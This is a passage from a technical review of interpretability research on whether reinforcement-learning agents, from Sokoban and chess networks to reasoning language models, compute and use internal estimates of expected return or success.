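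These numbers affect the agent's choices and carry crude information about outcomes, because a route that ends at a wall earns no reward. But they rank routes mainly by whether and how soon they connect. Like the weights of the best Tetris controllers, they order the options without predicting total reward.

Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the network's value output counts the squares on the planned routes. If so, the network calculates its estimate of return from its plan and doesn't use the estimate to choose the plan. A linear probe for return would probably still succeed, because it can add up the same squares. An experimenter who relied only on the probe would wrongly conclude that the agent uses estimated return to choose its plan.

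Four more networks with different random starts developed the same structures. But on boards much larger than those in training, the numbers fade along a route before it is complete. The original network solved zigzag levels only up to 15 squares wide, and multiplying some of its weights by 1.2 extended this to 25. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a network without memory and in a small maze game, but they leave open whether ordinary agents learn to plan in ordinary environments.

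### Look-ahead in Leela's policy

Leela Chess Zero's policy network picks a move in one pass, without memory or repeated steps. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether this pass includes any calculation of later moves. From 900,000 Lichess puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solves but a smaller version doesn't, so that simple rules of thumb would seldom be enough to solve them.

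They used activation patching, in which the experimenter makes a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that alters the best move. The network then runs on the original board, but with its activity at one square in one layer replaced by its activity from the run on the changed board. If the network becomes much less likely to choose the right move, the replaced activity carried information necessary for finding that move.

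The important square in the middle layers was the one where the player's next move after this one would land. Patching it in the tenth layer lowered the log-odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the destination of the immediate move, lowered them by only 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%. Jenner and colleagues also found a component that passes information from the later move's square to the immediate move's square. Cutting that link, one number out of about 1.5 million of its kind, changed the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

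A probe correctly predicted the player's second move from the current position in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of Leela. The trained network therefore computes part of a line of play, and its choice of move depends on that computation.

The experiments also show that the network uses information about what the line achieves. Some of its components follow the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. When Jenner and colleagues blocked these components from using information about what the piece would attack after its later move, the log-odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. A network that only stored a sequence of moves would not need that information. But detecting that a rook on a certain square gives checkmate involves only one outcome, and Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares the outcomes of different lines.

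*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work and found information about positions up to seven moves ahead, along with evidence that the network considers several lines of play. How far it looked ahead depended heavily on the position. Such a mechanism doesn't necessarily decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests on puzzles where the network ends up giving the right move little probability, and argues that learned preferences can override the look-ahead.

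### Value features in a newer Leela

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, analysed a later Leela network without deciding in advance what to look for. They trained substitute layers that rebuild the network's internal activity from a dictionary of 16,384 features per layer, with only 30 active on any square. Many features match a chess fact, such as an opposing knight on the square or a threat of checkmate.

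Two features in the last layer concern expected return. In about 90% of cases where the "high value" feature was active, the network's value output was above 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. The "low value" feature matched outputs below −0.8 in 83% of cases. These features describe the whole position, so increasing one's activation doesn't necessarily favour any particular move.

Lin and colleagues' case study altered tactical features instead. In one position, White can give checkmate by capturing a pawn with the queen. The network gives this move a probability of 29% and ranks it behind a pawn capture at 36%. When the experimenters copied the feature for "an opposing rook defends this square" onto the mating square, the probability of the mating move fell to 9%. When they removed a feature that marks one of White's pawns, far from the mate, the probability of the mating move rose to 91%.

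The network therefore uses facts about attack and defence to score its moves. A defended square makes the queen capture a worse move, so the network could use these facts to estimate that move's return or to set its preference for the move directly. The results fit both accounts. The substitute layers also explain as little as about 60% of a layer's variation, so an estimate could lie in the part they miss.

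Lin and colleagues compared the 100 features that most influenced each of Leela's top two moves and found an average overlap of 7%. Leela processes the moves separately enough that an experimenter could probably test it by altering its evaluation of one move while leaving its evaluation of the other mostly unchanged.

### When the policy and the critic share layers

The Sokoban network's policy shares its layers with a value output, as Leela's does. Training the value output puts information about return into these layers whether or not the policy needs it, so the return information that Lin and colleagues found there is weak evidence that the policy needs it.

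Changing the input doesn't show whether a policy depends on an estimate of return. Monroe and Chalmers describe a position where their chess transformer, playing Black, gives a 37% probability to a pawn move that traps a white rook, and rates its winning chances at 40%. Removing the white pawn that makes the trap work lowers the move's probability to 5% and the estimated winning chances to 17%. The lower value estimate may have changed the policy, or the loss of the trap may have changed both separately.

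*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) explains why a policy with its own network, separate from the critic's, might not need to represent return. In its example, a robot on an assembly line accepts or rejects parts. To act perfectly, the robot needs to know only whether the current part is faulty, but its return depends on how many parts are left. If each correct decision earns 1 point and there is no discount, the return for a robot that acts perfectly is 2 with two parts left and 10 with ten left, and it should accept a good part in both cases. A critic could predict this return perfectly from the number of remaining parts alone, but that number doesn't help the robot decide whether to accept a part.

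They then trained agents on 16 video games with computer-generated levels. The actor and critic either shared layers or used separate ones. They measured the mutual information (the number of bits one quantity gives about another) between the actor's internal activity and the return that followed. With PPO, the separate actor carried 37% more information about return than the shared layers did, although it was not trained to predict return.

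Garcin and colleagues traced the increase to the agents' experience. Training with a separate critic led the agents into situations where the screen contained more information about the return. The actor's representation captured about the same share of that information with shared layers (89.3%) as with separate ones (90.1%), a difference well within the margin of error.

So a policy can keep most of the available information about return without being directly trained to. This doesn't show that the policy computes an estimate of return, because mutual information counts any information from which return could be calculated, however complicated the calculation. The corridor robot's location units, for example, would score 100%. Comparing the information in the actor with the information in its input can't show whether it computed an estimate either, because processing an image can't add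 information about return. A linear probe is more useful, because it can predict return better from the network's activity than from the image if the network has done some of the calculation.

Actors sometimes played better with less information about return. When Garcin and colleagues also trained the actor to predict how the game changes from one step to the next, it generally held less of this information, yet it tended to score higher under two of the three training methods. Training the actor to predict returns also helped, provided the training data were large and varied. The researchers suggest that the actor benefits from any knowledge that holds across levels, and that it matters less whether this knowledge concerns return.

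Even when the policy and critic are separate networks, the critic also affects training by influencing which situations the agent visits. Policies trained without a critic, including some language models, would avoid this problem. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) estimates expected reward from a language model's internal states without a separate value network.

### The steps that researchers have carried out

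| Study | Policy shares layers with a value output | What the researchers read | What they compared it with | What they altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues, Sokoban | yes | planned moves | raw board | planned moves |
| Taufeeque and colleagues (2025), Sokoban | yes | planned moves | earlier probes | planned moves |
| Jenner and colleagues, chess | yes | a later move | untrained copy | activity at the later move's square |
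| Lin and colleagues, chess | yes | tactical facts, high and low value | chess rules and the network's value output | tactical facts |
| Garcin and colleagues, video games | no | information about return | raw input | nothing inside the trained network |

None of these studies raised a policy's estimate of return for one action and checked whether the policy then chose that action. None examined a policy trained without a critic.

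Sokoban would suit both tests. The game is small and has no randomness, so an experimenter can force each possible move, let the policy finish the level and record the exact return. That gives the true Q-value of every move, including those the policy never takes. If a linear probe could read these values from a policy trained without a critic, the experimenter could raise the encoded value of a lower-valued move above the rest and see whether the agent changed its move.

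## Looking for estimates of success in language models trained with reinforcement learning

The Sokoban and chess policies in the last section all shared layers with a value output. Many language models have never had such an output. Developers train them with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers, and the most common methods use no critic. If researchers can still read such a model's chance of success from its internal activity, that information can't have come from training a value output.

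A language model is a policy whose state is the prompt plus everything it has written so far, and whose action is the next token (a word or part of one). A checking program, the verifier, gives the finished answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. With no discounting, the expected return at any point is the probability that the model will finish with a right answer.

### Training against a group average

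Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, replaces the critic with a comparison between answers. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. It then makes every token of an answer more likely if the result is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

If the model writes four answers and two are right, the average reward is 0.5, so each right answer gets +0.5 and each wrong one gets −0.5. GRPO then divides these by the standard deviation of the four rewards, which is also 0.5, to give +1 and −1. The table shows the figures before this division.

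| Right answers out of four | Group average | Push on each right answer | Push on each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | – |

The model learns nothing from a prompt when its answers are all correct or all wrong, and DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, discards such prompts.

Training without a critic still uses an estimate of expected return, which is the group's average reward. But the algorithm calculates this average from the rewards, so the network never has to predict it. The algorithm also gives every token in an answer the same weight in the update, so the model isn't shown which part of a wrong answer caused the error.

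The count is a rough estimate. If the true chance of success is 50%, the average of four answers is typically off by 0.25, and the average of eight by 0.18. Writing more answers per prompt improves the estimate, but the same computation then covers fewer prompts. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* proves that, if the baseline is equally good either way, spreading a fixed number of answers over more prompts never makes the updates noisier and usually makes them less noisy. It proposes reading the baseline from the model's own activity instead.

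### Predicting the reward from the model's activity

In this method, the model writes two answers to each question. A linear probe uses data from one answer to predict the model's success rate on the question, and the algorithm uses that prediction as the baseline for the other answer. The probe's inputs are one layer's activations, averaged over the last few tokens of the question and of the reasoning, and three measures of the model's uncertainty about its next token.

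Without the swap, the probe would read an answer's own activity, from which it can partly predict whether that answer is right. Subtracting its prediction would then cancel some of the credit a right answer should receive. A 4-billion-parameter model trained without the swap averaged 40.7% across seven sets of maths contest problems, compared with 50.1% with it.

The researchers fitted the probe to 4,096 examples, then compared its predictions for new prompts with the share of correct answers in eight attempts. They also trained a critic as large as the policy on the same data. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured success rates for one maths dataset and one coding dataset.

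| Model | Maths, probe | Maths, critic | Coding, probe | Coding, critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

The probe had a higher correlation than the critic in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. But the comparison favours the probe, because the critic received only the question and the probe also had an attempt at the answer. When the probe used only Qwen3-4B's activity from reading maths questions, its correlation was 0.57, lower than the critic's. So in that test, a linear probe on the model's activity before it started writing predicted success less well than a separate network trained on the text of the question.

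Average uncertainty about the next token, which anyone can calculate from the model's output probabilities, gave a correlation of 0.78 by itself. Activity during the reasoning gave 0.82, and all the inputs together gave 0.83. Much of what the probe predicts could therefore come from the model being more uncertain about the next token on hard questions, without any internal estimate of success.

Using the probe as the baseline gave small gains over a full-size critic and DAPO. Averaged over 17 benchmarks, Qwen3-4B scored 50.2 before training and 58.1 after training with the probe, compared with 57.2 with the critic and 56.8 with DAPO. OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 34.8 before training and 49.9, 49.3 and 48.0 respectively after it.

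The expected reward can therefore be decoded, and the training algorithm uses it. The experiments don't alter it inside the model, so they don't show whether the model uses it to choose its words.

### Removing the neurons that carry the estimate

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for the neurons that hold information about likely success. A neuron here means one of the numbers that make up a layer's activity. The study mainly used versions of Alibaba's Qwen models that other researchers had trained on maths by reinforcement learning.

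Their probe is a small network with 1,024 hidden units, so it can do more of the calculation itself than a linear probe can. They trained it by temporal-difference learning, a standard way to train critics. Training moves the probe's prediction at each token towards its prediction at the next token, and moves the last prediction towards the actual reward. The discount is 0.99999 per token, so a right answer 1,000 tokens away is worth 0.99, and the prediction is close to the probability of success.

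Xu and colleagues then removed the probe's least important inputs. Its accuracy hardly changed even when only 1% remained, about 36 of the 3,584 numbers in a layer of the 7-billion-parameter model. They call these value neurons.

Accuracy here is the chance that the probe ranks a question the model will solve above one it won't, so 50% is guessing. Before the model had written anything, the probe's accuracy averaged 67% over four models and two benchmarks. Ranking questions by length alone gave 62%, and did better than the value neurons for the smallest model. Asking the models to state their confidence gave 52%. By the end of the answer, the probe's accuracy was mostly above 80%.

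To test whether the model needs these neurons, Xu and colleagues set 1% of the neurons in a single layer to zero and gave the model 500 maths problems. The intact model solved 75.2% of them. The last column is for neurons chosen the same way, but with a probe trained to predict the next token.

| Layer | Value neurons removed | Random neurons removed | Next-token neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
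| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% |

Removing the value neurons in layer 2 also cut accuracy on easier maths problems from 93.0% to 52.8%, and on science questions from 82.2% to 66.2%. Accuracy on two tests of factual recall changed little, from 42.6% to 46.2% and from 27.2% to 24.2%. Xu and colleagues suggest that the neurons may be specific to reward.

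The difference might instead come from the length of the answers. If the damage added a 5% chance of error to every step, a 20-step solution would avoid these errors 36% of the time and a one-step answer 95% of the time. The drop to 1.2% is also larger than we'd expect from losing only an estimate of success, since a model without one should still be able to write out routine solutions. These neurons probably carry other information that the later layers need.

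Setting neurons to zero doesn't raise or lower an estimate in a controlled way, so the test can't show whether the model's choices follow the estimate. Xu and colleagues call the results preliminary and note that the selected neurons might change if they fitted the probe to different answers, and might overlap with neurons that simply have large values. A probe can decode the estimate and the neurons matter for reasoning, but nobody has shown that the model uses the estimate.

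Xu and colleagues trained a second probe to predict how much each paragraph changes the model's chance of success. They call its most important inputs dopamine neurons, after the brain cells that signal reward prediction errors. At the end of each paragraph, the model wrote four candidates for the next one, and an outside program kept the one this probe scored highest. Averaged over three models, accuracy on the maths problems was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when the program picked a candidate at random. The decoded estimate can rank options well enough to improve accuracy, but here the program makes the choice, as it does for a chess value player.

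### Steering a model along a value axis

*The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) comes closer to the test described in the last section, in which an experimenter changes an estimate and observes the effect on the choice. It starts from a guessing game in which the player must rewrite a paragraph to meet a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and the only feedback is +1 or −1. After some failures the player works out the rule, and from then on it succeeds at the first attempt.

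Jiang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 such conversations and ran them through Qwen3-8B. In the first paragraph after the discovery, they compared the model's activity before and after the word or mark that satisfied the rule. The average difference is a direction in the model's activity, which they call the value axis. The axis also separated the two parts of a paragraph almost perfectly for 25 rules they hadn't used to build it.

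The axis also tracked success in maths, which has little in common with the guessing game. On 455 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the model's activity lay further along the axis when it was about to say that its answer was correct. Solutions in which the model changed its mind had lower values, with a sharp drop just before the change. On programming problems, values were higher for correct code than for code with shuffled lines, but the axis separated correct code less well from code with a subtle bug.

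They then steered the model by adding a multiple of the axis to its activity at every token. Steering towards high value made the model change course less often in its maths solutions and say more often that its answer was right. It also said "yes" less often when asked whether the answer was incorrect, so the axis doesn't just promote the word "yes". Its code became shorter, with fewer comments. Steering towards low value had the opposite effects, including long, rambling comments.

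The model's behaviour therefore depends on this direction, and it changes as we'd expect if the direction represented the chance that the current approach will work. This is the best evidence so far that a language model uses an estimate of success. But a direction that represents only a confident or hesitant manner could have much the same effects, and the steering tests measured that manner more than the quality of the model's decisions.

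In a task where the model picks one word from a list, steering the activity on one of the words towards high value on the axis did not make the model pick that word more often. It picked the word about 38% of the time without steering, and less often with strong steering in either direction. Steering with a second direction, built by contrasting whole paragraphs before and after the first positive feedback, raised the rate from 37.7% to 44.1%. Jiang and colleagues think this second direction represents how good something is, while the value axis represents the model's confidence in what it is doing. In reinforcement learning terms, the value axis behaves more like V, the value of the current state, than like Q, the value of each option.

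For the second result, Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of the model to prefer a particular word. The copies picked their word 88% of the time, up from 27%, but the axis gave that word the highest value in only 36% of trials, up from 21%. So in at least half of the trials, the model picked a word that the axis didn't rank first. When asked to use the preferred word in the names in their code, the copies also wrote fewer comments, just as if they had been steered towards high value. A variable's name doesn't make a program more likely to work, so here the axis is a poor estimate of success at the task.

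### Whether the estimate came from pretraining

Before reinforcement learning, developers pretrain a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Reinforcement learning might create an estimate of success or build on one the model learned in pretraining.

The idea that language models contain information about their own correctness predates current training methods. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to predict whether they could answer a question. Work in 2025 extended this to models that reason at length. Anum Afzal and colleagues found that a model's internal activity can be used to predict whether a chain of reasoning will succeed, even before the chain is finished. Anqi Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning models' internal activity can be used to predict whether an upcoming answer is right.

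Xu and colleagues compared the value neurons of Qwen-2.5-7B with those of two models trained from it by reinforcement learning. SimpleRL-Zoo was trained with GRPO, which uses no critic, and PPO-Zero with PPO, which uses one. If each set contains 36 neurons, the original model shares about 16 with each descendant, whereas random sets would usually share one or none. The two descendants share about 14 with each other. Much of the set was therefore in place before reinforcement learning, and training with a critic preserved about as much of it as training without one.

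Pretraining would plausibly supply such information. Written text is full of people trying something, noticing that it isn't working and starting again, and a model that tracked how well an argument was going could predict those turns better. Xu and colleagues offer a different motivation, the softmax relation between a policy's probabilities and Q, but that relation leaves out V, which their value probe predicts.

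Later training changes the estimates. Jiang and colleagues measured the value axis on about 57,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots. In the finished Qwen3-8B, a third of the prompts in the highest quarter by value asked it to extract information from a text, compared with none in the lowest quarter, and politically sensitive questions tended to get low values. The pretrained version showed neither pattern, but it might represent success along a slightly different direction, which this measurement would miss. When they trained the model further on simple maths problems, the values rose for new simple problems but not for a harder set.

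### Reading rewards from the model's probabilities

An outsider might also try to recover what a model has learned about reward without a probe, by comparing its output probabilities before and after training. Suppose training maximizes reward but penalizes the model for moving away from its starting probabilities, with a weight of β. In the best resulting policy, the reward of an answer y to a prompt x is, up to a constant for each prompt,

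reward = β × ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where π_ref is the model before training. If β is 1 and training doubles an answer's probability, the implied reward rises by 0.69. Every language model therefore defines an implicit reward model, which is an estimate of reward in the recoverable sense.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared this score with an explicit reward model, which applies a linear readout to a language model's internal activity. They trained both kinds from the same six language models on the same pairs of better and worse answers. The implicit models were usually worse at ranking new answers, especially paraphrased or translated ones. On maths and code, which the training data didn't cover, the implicit models did as well as the explicit ones or better.

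The theory explains why implicit models are weak on paraphrases. Training an implicit model to give an answer a higher reward raises the probability of those exact tokens, but it may leave the probability of the same answer in other words unchanged or even lower it. An explicit model computes its reward from its internal activity, which can be similar for two answers that mean the same thing.

Razin and colleagues also ruled out a more obvious explanation, that an implicit model has to learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. They proved that such a model can separate right answers from wrong ones by a margin δ while the total probability it gives to right answers grows by at most a factor of e^(δ/β). If δ is twice β, that probability could rise from one in a billion to seven in a billion. In an experiment, a model with a billion parameters learned to recognise routes that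 visit every point of a network once and return to the start. It ranked a valid route above an invalid one 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit version, but it never produced a valid route. This is the reverse of Feng and Zhong's circuit environment, in which a controller can play perfectly without being able to compute the values.

The result limits what we can learn from a language model's probabilities, because they mix the quality of an answer with its wording. Xu and colleagues tried a score of this kind in their test with four candidate paragraphs, using the change in log-probability from the base model to the trained one. Choosing by this score gave 63.5% accuracy, lower than choosing at random and well below the 72.3% from the probe of the model's activity.

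### Giving up on an approach in writing

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, and some of those tokens express estimates of success in words. For example, a model may write that a substitution isn't working and try another method. Of the 4,550 maths solutions that Jiang and colleagues collected, 1,584 contained a phrase such as "Wait" or "Let me reconsider". Since the verifier scores only the final answer, an abandoned attempt isn't penalised, though it makes the response longer. The model can therefore try a line of reasoning and drop it, much as a search program examines a move without playing it.

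Search as defined here also involves comparing possible futures, and a model can abandon an approach without doing that. Suppose its current approach has a 10% chance of success and a new one would have a 40% chance. A model that compares the two will switch, and so will a model that drops any approach with less than a 30% chance. On a harder problem, where every approach has a 10% chance, the first model stays with its current approach, while the second drops one approach after another until it runs out of space. Both models use an estimate of return, but the second only compares the estimate for its current approach with a threshold, like AlphaGo Zero's rule for resigning.

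The steering results fit both a model that compares its current approach with alternatives and one that switches whenever the value of its current approach falls below a fixed threshold. Lowering that value makes the model change course more often, but this doesn't show that it has evaluated an alternative. Testing the model on problems where every approach is poor would help to distinguish the two, because only a model with a fixed threshold should keep switching.

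Written reasoning also lacks the outside program that stores values and decides which line to examine next in AlphaZero's search. The text partly replaces that program, since the network reads its earlier attempts each time it produces a token, and a failed attempt can steer it away from similar ones. Writing can also improve the estimates, as it did for Shan and colleagues' critics. So a model that reasons in writing can search, and does so whenever its choice of approach depends on what it has worked out about where several approaches lead.

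However, the model may not base its decisions on the estimate it writes down. The drop along the value axis comes just before the model writes that it is changing course, so it may only be reporting a decision it has already made. This is easier to test than in a game-playing network because an experimenter can edit the text directly. They could take a solution in which the model judges an approach unlikely to work, rewrite that sentence to say the approach looks promising, and let the model continue. If the model then stays with the approach more often than after an edit to an unrelated sentence, it uses the written estimate. If it still gives up, its decision depends on something else, perhaps the rest of the text or an estimate in its internal activity.
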